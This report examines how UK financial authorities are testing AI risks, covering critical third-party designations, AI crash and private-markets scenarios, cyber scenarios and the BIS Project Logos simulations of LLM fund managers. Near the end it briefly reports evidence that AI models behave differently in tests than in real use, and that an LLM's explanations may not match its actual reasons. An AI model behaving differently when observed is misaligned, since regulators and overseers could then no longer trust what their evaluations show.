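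Hillier cited Mythos in her statement as a sign of how quickly the technology was moving. Breeden had signed the letter before Mythos launched, though people who read it that week could have taken it for the Bank's reply to the alarm. Mythos was relevant to the cyber and operational tests, which Breeden had covered in one sentence, and had little to do with traders selling at the same moment.

Hillier wrote to the governor about AI and cybersecurity on 25 June, and Bailey (2026) replied on 9 July in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*. He specified that the Bank's April commitment included the FPC's system-wide cyber stress tests. Because of the new models, he expected this work to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once and to problems that spread through shared technology suppliers. The work would also cover whether existing arrangements were adequate if firms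 had less time to contain an attack and recover.

Bailey added that the FPC had used three indicative scenarios to consider whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. The outcome depended on how fast firms could find and fix weaknesses, which skills the models acquired next, and how soon criminals got hold of them. In all three scenarios, firms might have far more weaknesses to assess and repair. This could threaten the financial system even if nobody attacked, because firms that patch their software in a hurry make mistakes that cause outages.

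Bailey gave no date for a cyber test that would include AI, but three months after the April letter, the Committee knew roughly what such a test would look for. His letter does not cover simulated traders, which were outside Hillier's subject.

### Critical third parties

Hillier's complaint of inertia was about the regime for critical outside suppliers. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But the rules apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, and by April 2026 it had designated none.

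It was unclear who was delaying the designation of critical third parties. FIN's *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* describes a hearing in November 2025 at which Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible, said that the first designations would come within a year, but that the regulators had to make recommendations before the Treasury could start its process. In January the Committee set the end of 2026 as a deadline for designating the major AI and cloud providers. It also wanted the FPC to monitor progress and, if necessary, use its power to make a formal recommendation to the Treasury.

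Breeden accepted the first half of the request to the FPC, writing that the FPC would keep monitoring the regime. She added that a supplier of AI services could fall under the regime if a failure of those services would endanger financial stability. She did not say whether the FPC would use its power to make recommendations. Rigby told the Committee that the Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, but would not name the companies it was considering. Hillier replied that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

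The first designations came in July, well before the Committee's deadline. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced on 10 July that four cloud companies would come under the regime on 13 July: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The later group is more mixed, and The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* notes that it includes suppliers of payments and of investment management technology.

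The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the nine companies. They can demand information, assess how well a company would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. The oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends, and banks and other firms remain responsible for their own choice of supplier. Rigby's successor, Rachel Blake, told the Committee in a letter of 10 July that designating a company implied no judgement on the quality of its services. She expected only a small number of designations in all, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on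 Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

The Treasury had acted on the January recommendation for cloud companies but left the position on AI unclear. The July announcement names Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, but doesn't list the services that regulators will oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models, are not among the nine companies designated. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector used them more.

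Even designating an AI developer would do little about herding, because the regime deals with services that fail or are disrupted. If a widely used model went offline, regulators could hold its supplier to a plan for restoring it, but if the model kept working and led many traders to sell the same bond, the service would not have failed. The same limit applies to BlackRock, which has supplied its Aladdin investment platform to financial institutions for more than 20 years. Firms that judge their holdings with the same software might well reach similar conclusions in a crisis, but the regulators' new oversight covers only the service's resilience.

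## AI in the Bank's scenario analysis and stress tests

Testing the financial system against AI requires assumptions about what AI will do. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) named four drivers of the outcome: how capable AI becomes, including whether AI systems learn to improve themselves; whether computing capacity keeps up with demand; which industries and tasks take up AI; and how companies use debt and shares to pay for the investment.

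The FPC adopted much the same list a week later in the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and pointed out that the four drivers interact. Businesses will not take up AI widely unless there are enough data centres to run it at a reasonable cost. AI companies cannot build those data centres without outside money, and investors provide the money because they expect businesses to take up AI. An analyst who changes one driver therefore has to reconsider the other three.

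### From assumptions to losses

The following scenario is an illustration, not one of the Bank's, and its numbers serve only to show the arithmetic.

In one hypothetical scenario, AI keeps improving but still needs people to check long pieces of work. Data centres open two years late because they cannot get enough electricity. By 2028, half as many businesses are paying for AI as investors had expected, and lenders demand higher interest to refinance AI companies' debts. These assumptions cover all four drivers and are consistent with each other, since late data centres and cautious customers would both worry lenders.

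The analyst next turns the story into a quarterly path for each economic quantity. Growth slows because companies cancel data centres and workers' productivity rises less than forecasters had expected. Share prices fall because investors expect lower earnings and will pay less for each pound of earnings, and the two effects multiply. If investors expected an AI company to earn £10 a share next year and valued it at 30 times those earnings, one share cost £300. If they now expect £8 and will pay only 20 times earnings, the price is £160, a fall of 47%. If AI companies make up half of the market and other shares fall by 10%, the whole market falls by about 28%.

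Suppose the interest rate on risky companies' debt rises from 7% to 10.5%. If a data-centre owner has to refinance £1 billion, its annual interest bill would rise from £70 million to £105 million. If it has only £90 million a year to pay interest, it defaults. Lenders who recover 60% of their money lose £400 million.

The analyst then models forced sales. A hedge fund that borrowed to buy AI shares has to give its lender more cash when the shares fall. If it also owns gilts, it may sell those instead because they are easier to sell, so a fall in AI shares can lower gilt prices too. The analyst estimates how far such sales push prices down, adds this to the original fall and recalculates everyone's losses, repeating the process until nobody else has to sell.

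This last step is the least certain, because the size of the fall depends on who is willing to buy. An analyst may be able to look up what a fund owns and owes, but has to guess how its managers will behave. The Bank can avoid some of this guesswork by giving firms the paths for growth, prices and interest rates and asking what they would lose and how they would respond. The scenario then becomes part of a stress test or a system-wide exercise.

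### A crash in AI shares

*All chips in!* (October 2025), by Bank of England staff, examined the danger from AI share prices. Thirty companies heavily affected by AI then made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from 26% in late 2022. The typical AI share cost 31 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 19 times for the index as a whole.

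Such prices could be justified if the earnings arrive. But the staff listed several things that could change investors' minds, including slow adoption, a shortage of power and a technical advance that made huge data centres less necessary. Progress in AI can therefore lower the price of AI shares, as it did in January 2025, when shares of many companies that supply AI developers fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model.

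The staff did not think a crash would necessarily threaten financial stability, because until 2025 investors had mostly backed AI by buying shares. Someone who owns shares outright loses money when they fall but does not have to sell. The danger grows with debt, some of which regulators may not see. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed when it could not meet demands for cash on bets it had made with borrowed money on several technology companies, exposing the large banks that had financed it to losses.

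By December 2025 the Bank was focusing more on debt. According to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, the Bank expected trillions of dollars of borrowing to fund AI's growth over five years, and warned that this debt would increase the risk to financial stability if AI companies lost value.

In July 2026 the Bank of England modelled a hypothetical crash in which investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, and US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens persistently. The Bank estimated that this would lower UK output by 2.2 percentage points, with more expensive credit accounting for about half of the fall and lower share prices for about 36%. AI companies make up much less of the UK stock market than of the US market, but a US crash can still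 hurt the UK because it makes borrowing more expensive everywhere.

The Bank found the result fairly reassuring for UK banks because it judged that the economic effects of the AI crash fell within the range of its 2025 stress test and one it ran on its own models in 2024. The 2025 test included a 5% contraction in the economy, and the banks came through it with enough capital to keep lending.

The Bank's analysis offers more limited reassurance about markets. In this analysis, the markets for US and UK government bonds kept working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. It also described ways the fall in share prices could cause further falls, such as through funds that all buy what has been rising, but it did not quantify forced sales in its account of the scenario.

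The speed of the fall also matters. After the conflict in the Middle East broke out in early 2026, hedge funds sold about twice the value of gilts that pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank stepped in, or about a quarter more after adjusting for the gilts' sensitivity to interest rates. But the 2026 sales were spread over a month rather than a week, and the market coped. A crash that unfolds over six quarters gives investors time to raise cash and find buyers, so it is a mild test of the rush to sell that the Bank fears from AI traders.

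### AI debt and the companies that AI disrupts

The debt grew quickly during 2026. The July report looked at the "hyperscalers", the five large technology companies building most of the data centres (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle). At the end of 2025 they accounted for only 3% of outstanding American corporate debt with high credit ratings, but they issued more than 15% of the new debt in the first months of 2026. Analysts also kept raising their forecasts of how much the five would invest in 2028, from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by July 2026.

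In November, Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, by the Bank's latest figure, the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. This covers only new borrowing, not older debts or promised future payments such as long leases and guarantees. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total commitments, including promised future payments, at over $4 trillion, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

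Several features of the borrowing could make losses larger than a lender expects. A technology company may invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the technology company's products, so a fall in demand hurts both. Much of the debt lasts more than ten years, but a data centre may become outdated sooner if it cannot house the latest chips. Borrowers also use separate legal entities to keep debts off their balance sheets, which makes it harder to work out who would bear a loss. An analyst running an AI scenario has to estimate these exposures before tracing any losses.

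AI shares swung sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Bank of England thought some hedge funds had made the swings larger by reducing their borrowing, but its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that stress had spread little between markets. This is some evidence that the system could absorb a moderate fall. Even so, the FPC thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread, because AI financing was creating more links between markets.

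Lenders can also lose money because AI succeeds. In early 2026 investors marked down software companies after new AI releases made them doubt whether the companies' businesses would last. The same could happen to other borrowers whose work AI can do more cheaply. The July report notes that some financial firms already consider how AI might affect a business when deciding whether to lend to it. This check protects a lender from a bad loan, but it does not show how many lenders have backed the same vulnerable industry.

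### Why the Bank asks firms twice

In the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), firms report how they would act, so analysts have to guess less about their behaviour. The first exercise covered gilts, corporate bonds and the markets that support them. Its main finding concerned the gilt repo market, where firms take out short-term loans against their gilts. Many funds were counting on loans there that the banks did not intend to make.

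Investors who needed cash withdrew it from money market and other funds, which then had to sell assets to pay them. Meanwhile, banks worried about whether borrowers could repay, so they intended to lend for shorter periods, be choosier about clients and lend less cash against each gilt.

A fund may be counting on a loan that its bank would refuse. Testing the fund alone would miss this, and testing only the bank would count its caution as a strength. Once a first round has revealed the mismatch, a second can show what the fund would do without the loan, which may be to sell gilts at the same time as everyone else.

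Lenders' caution can also do harm even if they sell nothing. tradingcenter.it's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* gives a hypothetical example in which ten lenders each plan €100 million of new loans. If each cuts its plan by 20%, businesses are €200 million short. Some businesses can postpone an investment or find another lender, but the gap remains if each lender assumes another will fill it.

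Results from an exercise like this can go out of date quickly. At the time of the first SWES, hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market. By June 2026 they were borrowing about £85 billion, which leaves them more exposed if banks cut back lending. The exercise also has only two rounds, whereas traders in a real market react to one another continuously, and AI agents could react faster than people.

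Breeden argued in June that AI makes exercises with several rounds more important and should change how the Bank runs them. She suggested that AI could combine many kinds of data to work out how things might go wrong. The Bank might also use a "digital twin", a computer replica of the financial system, to simulate how firms affect one another. It could then run far more rounds than risk managers would have time for, though the result would again depend on assumptions about behaviour.

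### The private-markets exercise

The Bank launched its second SWES, on private markets, in December 2025. These markets include private equity funds, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. According to the Bank, companies backed by private equity employ more than two million people in the UK, about 10% of private-sector workers.

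Forty-six institutions are taking part voluntarily, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and 17 managers of private funds. In June 2026 they received a scenario with around 200 paths for economic and financial quantities. The firms again answer in two rounds, as set out in the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). The Bank will look for cases where many firms do the same thing, or where one group relies on help that another does not plan to give.

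The scenario begins with a geopolitical conflict that disrupts trade and raises energy prices. AI comes in as one of several problems.

| Period | Economy and markets | AI's part in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | UK shares fall by about 30% and US shares by about 35%. UK inflation peaks at 7%. | Costly energy and scarce hardware slow the development of new models. Fear of competition from AI pushes down the value of software companies. |
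| Year 2 | UK output reaches its low point, 4% below the start. Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, peaks at 7%, and risky companies pay about 18% to borrow in sterling. | Defaults rise sharply, with technology among the worst-hit industries. |
| Years 3 to 5 | The economy recovers slowly, and UK output is still 2% below its starting level at the end. | The economic gains from AI come more slowly than people expected, which holds back the recovery. |

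By the second year, UK technology companies have lost 20% of their revenue and half of their share value. The slow recovery could matter just as much, because many companies would have to replace their loans while interest rates were still high and the expected help from AI had not arrived. The fund managers in the exercise gave the Bank information on more than 520 UK companies that they own or lend to. The typical company had debts of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and certain other costs. Only about 5% of the private credit was due by the end of 2027, but half was due by 2030.

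The Bank is likely to learn a lot from the exercise about how lenders behave in a long downturn, but less about AI. The scenario combines an AI setback with an energy shock and very high interest rates, so the Bank will not be able to isolate the setback's effects unless it reruns parts of the scenario without it. The Bank's published questions concern lending, investment and the effect on businesses, and none covers the participating firms' own use of AI.

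AI falls short of expectations in both this scenario and the Bank's July crash scenario. Neither explores a future in which AI advances so fast that lenders lose money on the companies and workers it displaces, although fear of such a future lowers software prices in the private-markets scenario. The Bank has left AI's effects on jobs to later work. Breeden promised that the stress tests would cover a wide range of AI outcomes, which will be hard to do without a scenario in which AI succeeds rapidly.

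On 18 November Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, spoke about the exercise at a credit conference in London. According to tradingcenter.it, Bloomberg reported that the interim results were close to publication. The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

### A possible AI exercise

Disruption from AI is one option for the third SWES, according to unnamed people familiar with the discussions. One of them said that the Bank had made no decision, and another said that there were other options. Their accounts appear in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal republished on 21 October.

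This goes a little further than Hall, who a year earlier had told MPs only that such an exercise was possible. Bloomberg linked the interest to officials' worries about a share bubble, cyber-attacks and AI agents that trade alike. These risks would need quite different exercises. A bubble scenario could follow the existing format with new price paths. To study AI agents, the Bank would have to ask firms which systems they use, what limits they have set and who can switch the systems off. It might also need firms to run the systems on simulated prices.

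An AI exercise would also take time. The first SWES lasted 17 months, and the second will have taken at least a year from its launch. If the Bank waits for the private-markets report before starting a third, on AI, and works at the pace of the first, it would not publish the results until 2028.

### Cyber and operational tests

Cyber and operational tests usually start with a service outage rather than a fall in prices. The Bank assumes that some failures will happen, so testers examine how soon a firm could restore a service such as payments and what would happen to other firms in the meantime. An outage can happen without an attack. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption, which Breeden cited as a warning about firms installing updates in a hurry.

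The FPC's three indicative scenarios for AI and cyber risk, which Bailey mentioned to Hillier, use the same method as the asset-price scenarios but have different drivers. In the most favourable scenario, firms find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them on a large scale, though firms may come to depend on a few AI companies for their defences. In the next, the largest firms protect themselves well, but a smaller supplier that many of them share runs into trouble, which affects several at once. The supplier might suffer an attack or shut down a service as a precaution. In the worst case, AI improves quickly, criminals soon get access to it, and weaknesses accumulate faster than firms can fix them. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading and settlement.

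The shared-supplier scenario is the best argument for testing firms together, because each large firm might pass a test of its own defences. The Bank already has a Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, and Breeden wants the authorities to improve their tools for testing what happens when many firms are in trouble at once. The Bank is also considering whether firms need stronger ways to recover, such as the ability to rebuild a damaged system from scratch or a backup facility that could keep a minimum service going. Tests could help it decide whether the extra protection is worth the cost.

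The two AI attack scenarios that Breeden cited in April came from a taskforce under the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). A firm can use them to rehearse its response and look for gaps in its plans. Firms that rehearse separately will learn more about their own plans than about a failure that affects them all.

The two scenarios may also need updating. CMORG published them before Anthropic launched Mythos, and Bailey has since told Hillier that, with the newest models, a scenario must be more severe to count as "severe but plausible". CMORG issued separate guidance on these models in June 2026.

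### Whether general tests are enough

The Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests. By early December 2026 the Bank had not announced one, but it had included AI in its general tests and analysis.

One argument against a separate AI stress test is that a bank's losses depend mainly on how far output, asset prices and interest rates move, and much less on what moved them. UK banks have already withstood a deeper recession in a stress test than the one in the Bank's AI crash scenario, so they would probably learn little from repeating the test with AI as the cause. A test that combines AI with other risks may even be more realistic, since the FPC's main concern in November was that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time.

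Recessions of the same size can hurt different lenders. The FPC warned in July that firms' stress tests might not capture new links between investments, such as those between technology companies and the utilities that power them. A bank could pass a general stress test and still have lent to data centres, electricity suppliers and hedge funds that would all get into difficulty in an AI slump. Only a scenario with enough detail about AI would reveal that concentration.

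The Committee also wanted firms to prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems. In the Bank's price scenarios, AI is a source of bad news to which people react. Such tests can cover a fall in AI shares well enough if the Bank varies the scenarios and looks closely at who has lent to whom. They do not prepare firms for shocks caused by automated trading, which the Bank is studying separately with simulated traders.

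## Project Logos: simulating AI fund managers

Breeden's April letter referred to unnamed foreign counterparts helping the Bank to simulate AI trading agents. They are almost certainly its partners in Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched on 4 June 2026. BIS's launch notice, *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated financial market in which LLM-based agents act as portfolio managers. The Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, are working on the project with two centres of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops experimental technology for central banks.

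### From the letter to the project

In her speech of 30 June, Breeden said the Bank was experimenting with the Innovation Hub and the Bundesbank on "simulation methods" to learn which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding. Her footnote to that sentence cites Project Logos, and another refers readers to her April letter for the Bank's wider programme of work on AI. The Bank may have other partners abroad for similar work, but these are the ones it has named.

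BIS's poster for the project lists five aims:

1. Observe how LLM-based agents behave in market-like settings.
2. Compare them with agents that follow fixed rules of thumb.
3. Identify what causes agents to act alike.
4. Examine how agents amplify shocks when markets are under stress or the outlook is uncertain.
5. Explore interventions that could shape the agents' behaviour.

The third and fourth aims match the purpose Breeden gave MPs in April. The fifth is slightly firmer than her statement that the work "could" explore remedies.

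The partners have promised a proof of concept and a report. The proof of concept will presumably include the core simulation architecture and experimental framework mentioned in the poster, and the report will presumably cover the other items listed there, which are observations and metrics on AI behaviour and areas for further research. BIS wants central banks to be able to reuse the simulator for later studies. This could be more useful than the first findings, because companies replace their LLMs so often that any findings will soon be about an old model.

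By early December 2026 the partners had published no results, and BIS had announced no date for the report. BIS's project page, last updated on launch day, listed the project as ongoing. On 27 November Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank "is examining" autonomous trading through Logos but mentioned no findings. The FPC warned that month about groups of AI agents that act in ways nobody intended, but the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) attributes that warning to "recent incidents" and places it in a discussion of cyber and operational risk, not trading.

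Logos also covers only one kind of AI trading agent, the portfolio manager, which divides money among assets such as shares, bonds and cash. Trading agents range from programs that buy and sell within milliseconds to ones that review a pension fund's investments once a month, and portfolio managers are nearer the slow end. BIS wants to see how LLM-based managers interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. It says it is worried that common AI infrastructure, such as a few widely used LLMs, could make decisions across the financial sector more alike. Breeden made the same argument in Hong Kong in 2024. Logos will probably reveal less about high-frequency market making, where Hall expected advanced AI to arrive fastest.

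### One round of a simulated market

Logos will be an agent-based model. In each round, which might represent a day, the managers receive information, make decisions and send orders, which set the price for the next round.

Suppose two managers each hold £60 million of shares and £40 million of bonds. At the start of a round they learn that share prices have fallen by 10%, so each now has £54 million of shares and a portfolio worth £94 million. The first manager follows a rule to keep 60% of its portfolio in shares. It now needs £56.4 million of shares to do that, so it orders another £2.4 million. The second manager follows a rule to sell half its shares if its portfolio loses more than 5%. The portfolio has lost 6%, so it orders the sale of £27 million of shares.

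The computer adds up the orders and works out a new price. If every £10 million of net sales lowers the price by 1%, the £24.6 million in this round lowers it by about 2.5%. Both managers see the new price at the start of the next round, along with any news that the researcher has scheduled. The first manager will buy a little more. The second may sell again, depending on whether its rule applies once or every time. Any second fall in the share price would result from the interaction of the managers' two simple rules and the price formula, without anyone having programmed it.

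Some models replace the price formula with an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. A trader can send a market order, which trades at once at the best price on the list, or a limit order, which waits for a stated price. Unlike a fixed formula, an order book shows how even a small sale can move the price a long way if the traders who usually offer to buy withdraw their orders. In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez-Lira found that LLMs can handle both kinds of order in a simulated stock market. The Logos launch notice does not specify how prices will form.

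### When every manager has the same trigger

A smaller example, which is not the project's own model, shows why researchers care whether managers are alike. In it, 100 managers own an asset priced at 100. Each has a trigger, the percentage fall in price at which they sell everything, and each manager's sale lowers the price by 0.1. Bad news then lowers the price by 5.

In the first version, five managers have their trigger at each percentage point from 1% to 20%. The fall of 5% sets off the 25 managers with triggers of 5% or less. Their sales lower the price by another 2.5 percentage points, so the total fall is now 7.5%. That sets off the ten managers at 6% and 7%, and the fall reaches 8.5%. The five managers at 8% sell next, which takes it to 9%, and then the five at 9%, which takes it to 9.5%. The next trigger is at 10%, so the selling stops after 45 managers have sold.

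Now suppose every manager has a trigger of 5%. The bad news makes all 100 sell at once, which lowers the price by another 10, for a total fall of 15. If every manager has a trigger of 6% instead, nobody sells and the total fall is 5. Raising the shared trigger by one percentage point therefore changes the outcome from the worst of the three to the best.

Repeating the example with slightly smaller and larger shocks gives these total falls:

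| Fall caused by the news | Triggers spread from 1% to 20% | All triggers at 5% | All triggers at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 16 | 16 |

When managers differ, each extra point of bad news adds two points to the total fall, whereas the outcome is all or nothing when they are identical. After a small shock, the markets with identical managers are calmer. A supervisor who watched such a market cope well with several small shocks could conclude that it was safer than a varied one, but those shocks would not show how it would react to a shock one point larger.

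A mixed market can be dangerous in another way. Suppose 60 managers share the 6% trigger and the other 40 have triggers spread from 1% to 20%, two at each percentage point. A 5% shock would not make the 60 sell if they were alone in the market. But it triggers ten of the others, whose sales deepen the fall to 6%, and all 60 then sell. By the end, 86 managers have sold and the price is down 13.6%. An experiment with only one kind of manager would miss this, so Logos would be worth running with LLM-based and rule-based managers in the same market, as well as comparing them separately.

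The example leaves out a lot, including buyers. In a real market, some investors would see a fall of 10% as a bargain, and their purchases would soften the fall. The example also gives each sale the same effect on the price, which understates the fall in a panic, when the hundredth seller would probably get a much worse price than the first.

### The Bank's earlier models

Central banks have used agent-based models for about two decades, first to study payment systems and then, after the 2007–09 crisis, mostly to study financial stability. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, surveys this research. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, was an early advocate of these models.

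Several of the Bank's own models deal with the kinds of selling that worry the FPC. In 2018, Kårvik and colleagues built one with an order book to study flash crashes. Flash crashes became more common when the high-frequency traders in the model traded faster. Circuit breakers that responded to large price moves made the crashes rarer and smaller. In the same year, Braun-Munzinger and colleagues modelled funds that invest in corporate bonds. They found that a larger share of passive funds, which track an index instead of choosing bonds, could increase the risk of rare but very large jumps in yields. The damage was smaller if investors withdrew their money over a longer period.

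Other Bank models trace how losses spread from one kind of institution to another. Caccioli and colleagues (2024) simulated UK banks, insurers and investment funds that own some of the same assets, so a forced sale by one lowers the value of what the others hold. Kotlicki and colleagues (2022) studied reinsurance, in which an insurer pays another company to take on part of its risk. If that company fails, the insurer loses that protection.

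Variety among traders does not always help, according to other research in the survey. Bookstaber and colleagues (2015), at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that big differences in how often traders make decisions can increase the chance of extreme price moves. A pause in trading helps by letting slow traders catch up with fast ones. So the lesson of the trigger example applies to what makes managers sell, but not necessarily to how quickly they act. This could matter if some funds let an AI agent revise their portfolios every hour while others wait for a monthly committee.

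The survey also shows why the fifth aim of Logos, trying out interventions, needs a simulation. Kerbl (2011), at Austria's central bank, tested several rules in a model of investors who buy with borrowed money. A ban on short selling (a way to bet that a price will fall) made prices steadier in general but extreme losses more likely. A transaction tax made crashes rarer but increased everyday price swings. Only a compulsory limit on risk made both prices steadier and trading easier. These trade-offs would be hard to predict by looking at one investor at a time.

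The Bank has since made this kind of work permanent. Risk.net reported in *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses* that the Bank was setting up a team of roughly six to ten people to continue the work begun by its first system-wide exercise. The team would simulate stress across whole markets, including how investors such as funds interact with the banks that serve them, starting with agent-based models. Neither Breeden nor BIS has publicly linked this team to Logos. The team would be an obvious choice to take over the simulator once the project ends, because it could add AI managers to its models of funds and banks.

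### Replacing the rules with a language model

Borsos and colleagues use a definition of agent-based models in which agents interact "through prescribed rules". Some rules are easy to justify, such as one that makes a fund sell assets when its investors ask for more money than it has in cash. A rule for when a manager loses confidence is much harder to justify, and the researcher often has to guess. Logos avoids that guess for some of its managers by letting an LLM decide.

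The rest of the loop can stay the same. A program would write each manager's prompt, including any limits on what the manager may own. The LLM might reply with an allocation of 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% cash. The program would check the reply against those limits, work out the necessary orders and send them to the simulated market.

An LLM can react to a headline for which nobody has written a rule. But this flexibility means the researcher no longer knows in advance why a manager sells, and an LLM may have no fixed trigger. It might hold on after a fall of 8% if the news is encouraging, but sell after a fall of 4% if the news is bad. Lopez-Lira similarly says that LLM trading has no clear rules or objective function. Researchers can ask the LLM for its reasons, but its explanation may not be the actual reason for the decision.

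LLMs can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher has to repeat each run many times and look at the range of outcomes. With 100 managers and 250 trading days, a single run needs 25,000 decisions, and repeating 20 different set-ups 100 times each would need 50 million. A rule-based model could do the same work on an ordinary computer, which is another reason to keep it for comparison.

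### What the researchers can vary

The researchers can find out why managers act alike by changing one setting at a time, most obviously the LLM. They could give every manager the same LLM, then repeat the run with LLMs from several companies. If the managers sold together only in the first run, that would support the worry about a few dominant suppliers. But companies train their LLMs on much of the same text, so managers using different LLMs might still sell together. In that case, a more competitive AI industry would offer less protection than Breeden's argument about suppliers implies.

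Funds may also give their AI managers different prompts, such as to protect pensioners' savings or to beat the market. Lopez-Lira found LLM traders very sensitive to their instructions, so different prompts might be enough to make copies of one LLM behave differently. An experiment on prompts would test Amandeep Luther's argument to MPs that two firms could get different results from the same model. It might also show that the differences disappear in a crisis, when bad news outweighs the long-term goals in the prompt.

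The researchers could also give managers different news, which would help to show whether the managers sell together because they saw the same headline or because they share an LLM. The content of the news matters too. When a company reports that it cannot pay its debts, selling its bonds is sensible, and human managers would probably do the same. Herding would be more worrying if the managers all reacted to a rumour or misread an ambiguous statement in the same way.

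Constraints include limits on losses, rules about how much cash to hold, and the terms on which a manager has borrowed. They can force managers to sell regardless of their views. The LDI funds in 2022 had to sell gilts because of how they had borrowed, and a cleverer manager with the same debts would have faced the same demand for cash. If LLM-based managers herd only when the constraints are tight, regulators might do better to focus on the constraints than on the AI.

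### Choosing a fair comparison

The comparison with rule-based managers should show how much of the selling is due to the LLMs. Some herding can occur without them, because every manager sees the same falling price. If rule-based managers in the same market sell together almost as often as LLM-based ones, the LLMs are adding little to the herding.

But the result depends heavily on the rules the researchers choose. In the trigger example, the same shock caused a total fall of 5, 9.5 or 15, depending on the rules, without any AI. If the price fell by 12 in a market of LLM managers, that market would look stable compared with one set of rule-based managers and alarming compared with another. A finding that LLMs herd more than rule-based managers would therefore mean little unless the report explained where the rules came from. The researchers could base the rules on how real funds have traded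 in past crises, or publish results for several different sets of rules. BIS says it will compare the two kinds of manager "under controlled conditions" but has not yet said how it will choose the rules.

LLM-based managers are also only one kind of AI trader. Many trading firms prefer reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* that the two kinds of AI can behave very differently in the same simulated fund, so a reassuring result from Logos would not show that reinforcement-learning traders pose little risk.

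### Whether the simulated market is realistic

A simulation of a real crisis, such as the one in the gilt market in September 2022, could measure an LLM's memory instead of its judgement, because its training data probably includes accounts of the crisis. A manager that recognised the events might buy gilts on 27 September because its training data showed that the Bank stepped in the next day. Researchers can avoid this by changing names, dates and numbers or by inventing a new crisis.

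Researchers usually test a simulated market's realism by checking whether it has the statistical patterns of real ones. In real markets, for example, very large price moves happen more often than a bell curve would predict, and turbulent days tend to follow one another. According to Borsos and colleagues, models of flash crashes have reproduced several such patterns. A model that passes these checks could still be wrong about how fund managers make decisions, since quite different rules can produce similar-looking prices.

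It is also unclear whether an LLM would manage simulated money as it would real money. In her June speech Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. She was speaking about AI models in general, but the problem applies directly to a project whose main method is to observe LLMs in an artificial setting. An LLM might take more risks than it would with a pension fund if it treated the market as a game. If it treated the exercise as a safety test, it might be unusually careful, which would make the simulated market look calmer than a real one. The researchers could check for this by varying how realistic the prompts are and seeing whether the managers' decisions change.

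## What published simulations say about AI traders and herding

Project Logos has not yet published results, but researchers outside the Bank have published simulations of AI traders. Their findings on herding differ. In some studies, LLMs keep prices closer to an asset's true value than people or traders acting at random do. In others, AI traders rush together to withdraw from a sound fund or collectively push a price in the wrong direction.

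### LLMs in a herding experiment

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, using LLMs in place of people. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. The original experiment, which Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, involved 32 professionals from financial firms in London.

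The participants trade one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal odds and starts at a price of 50. Each receives a private hint about the value and can see what earlier traders did. The hint is right 70% of the time. They trade one at a time, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade. In every round, each participant states what they would do after a good hint and after a bad one. Anyone who would make the same trade in both cases is ignoring the hint. Hansen and Lee count this as herding if the trade also matches what most earlier traders did.

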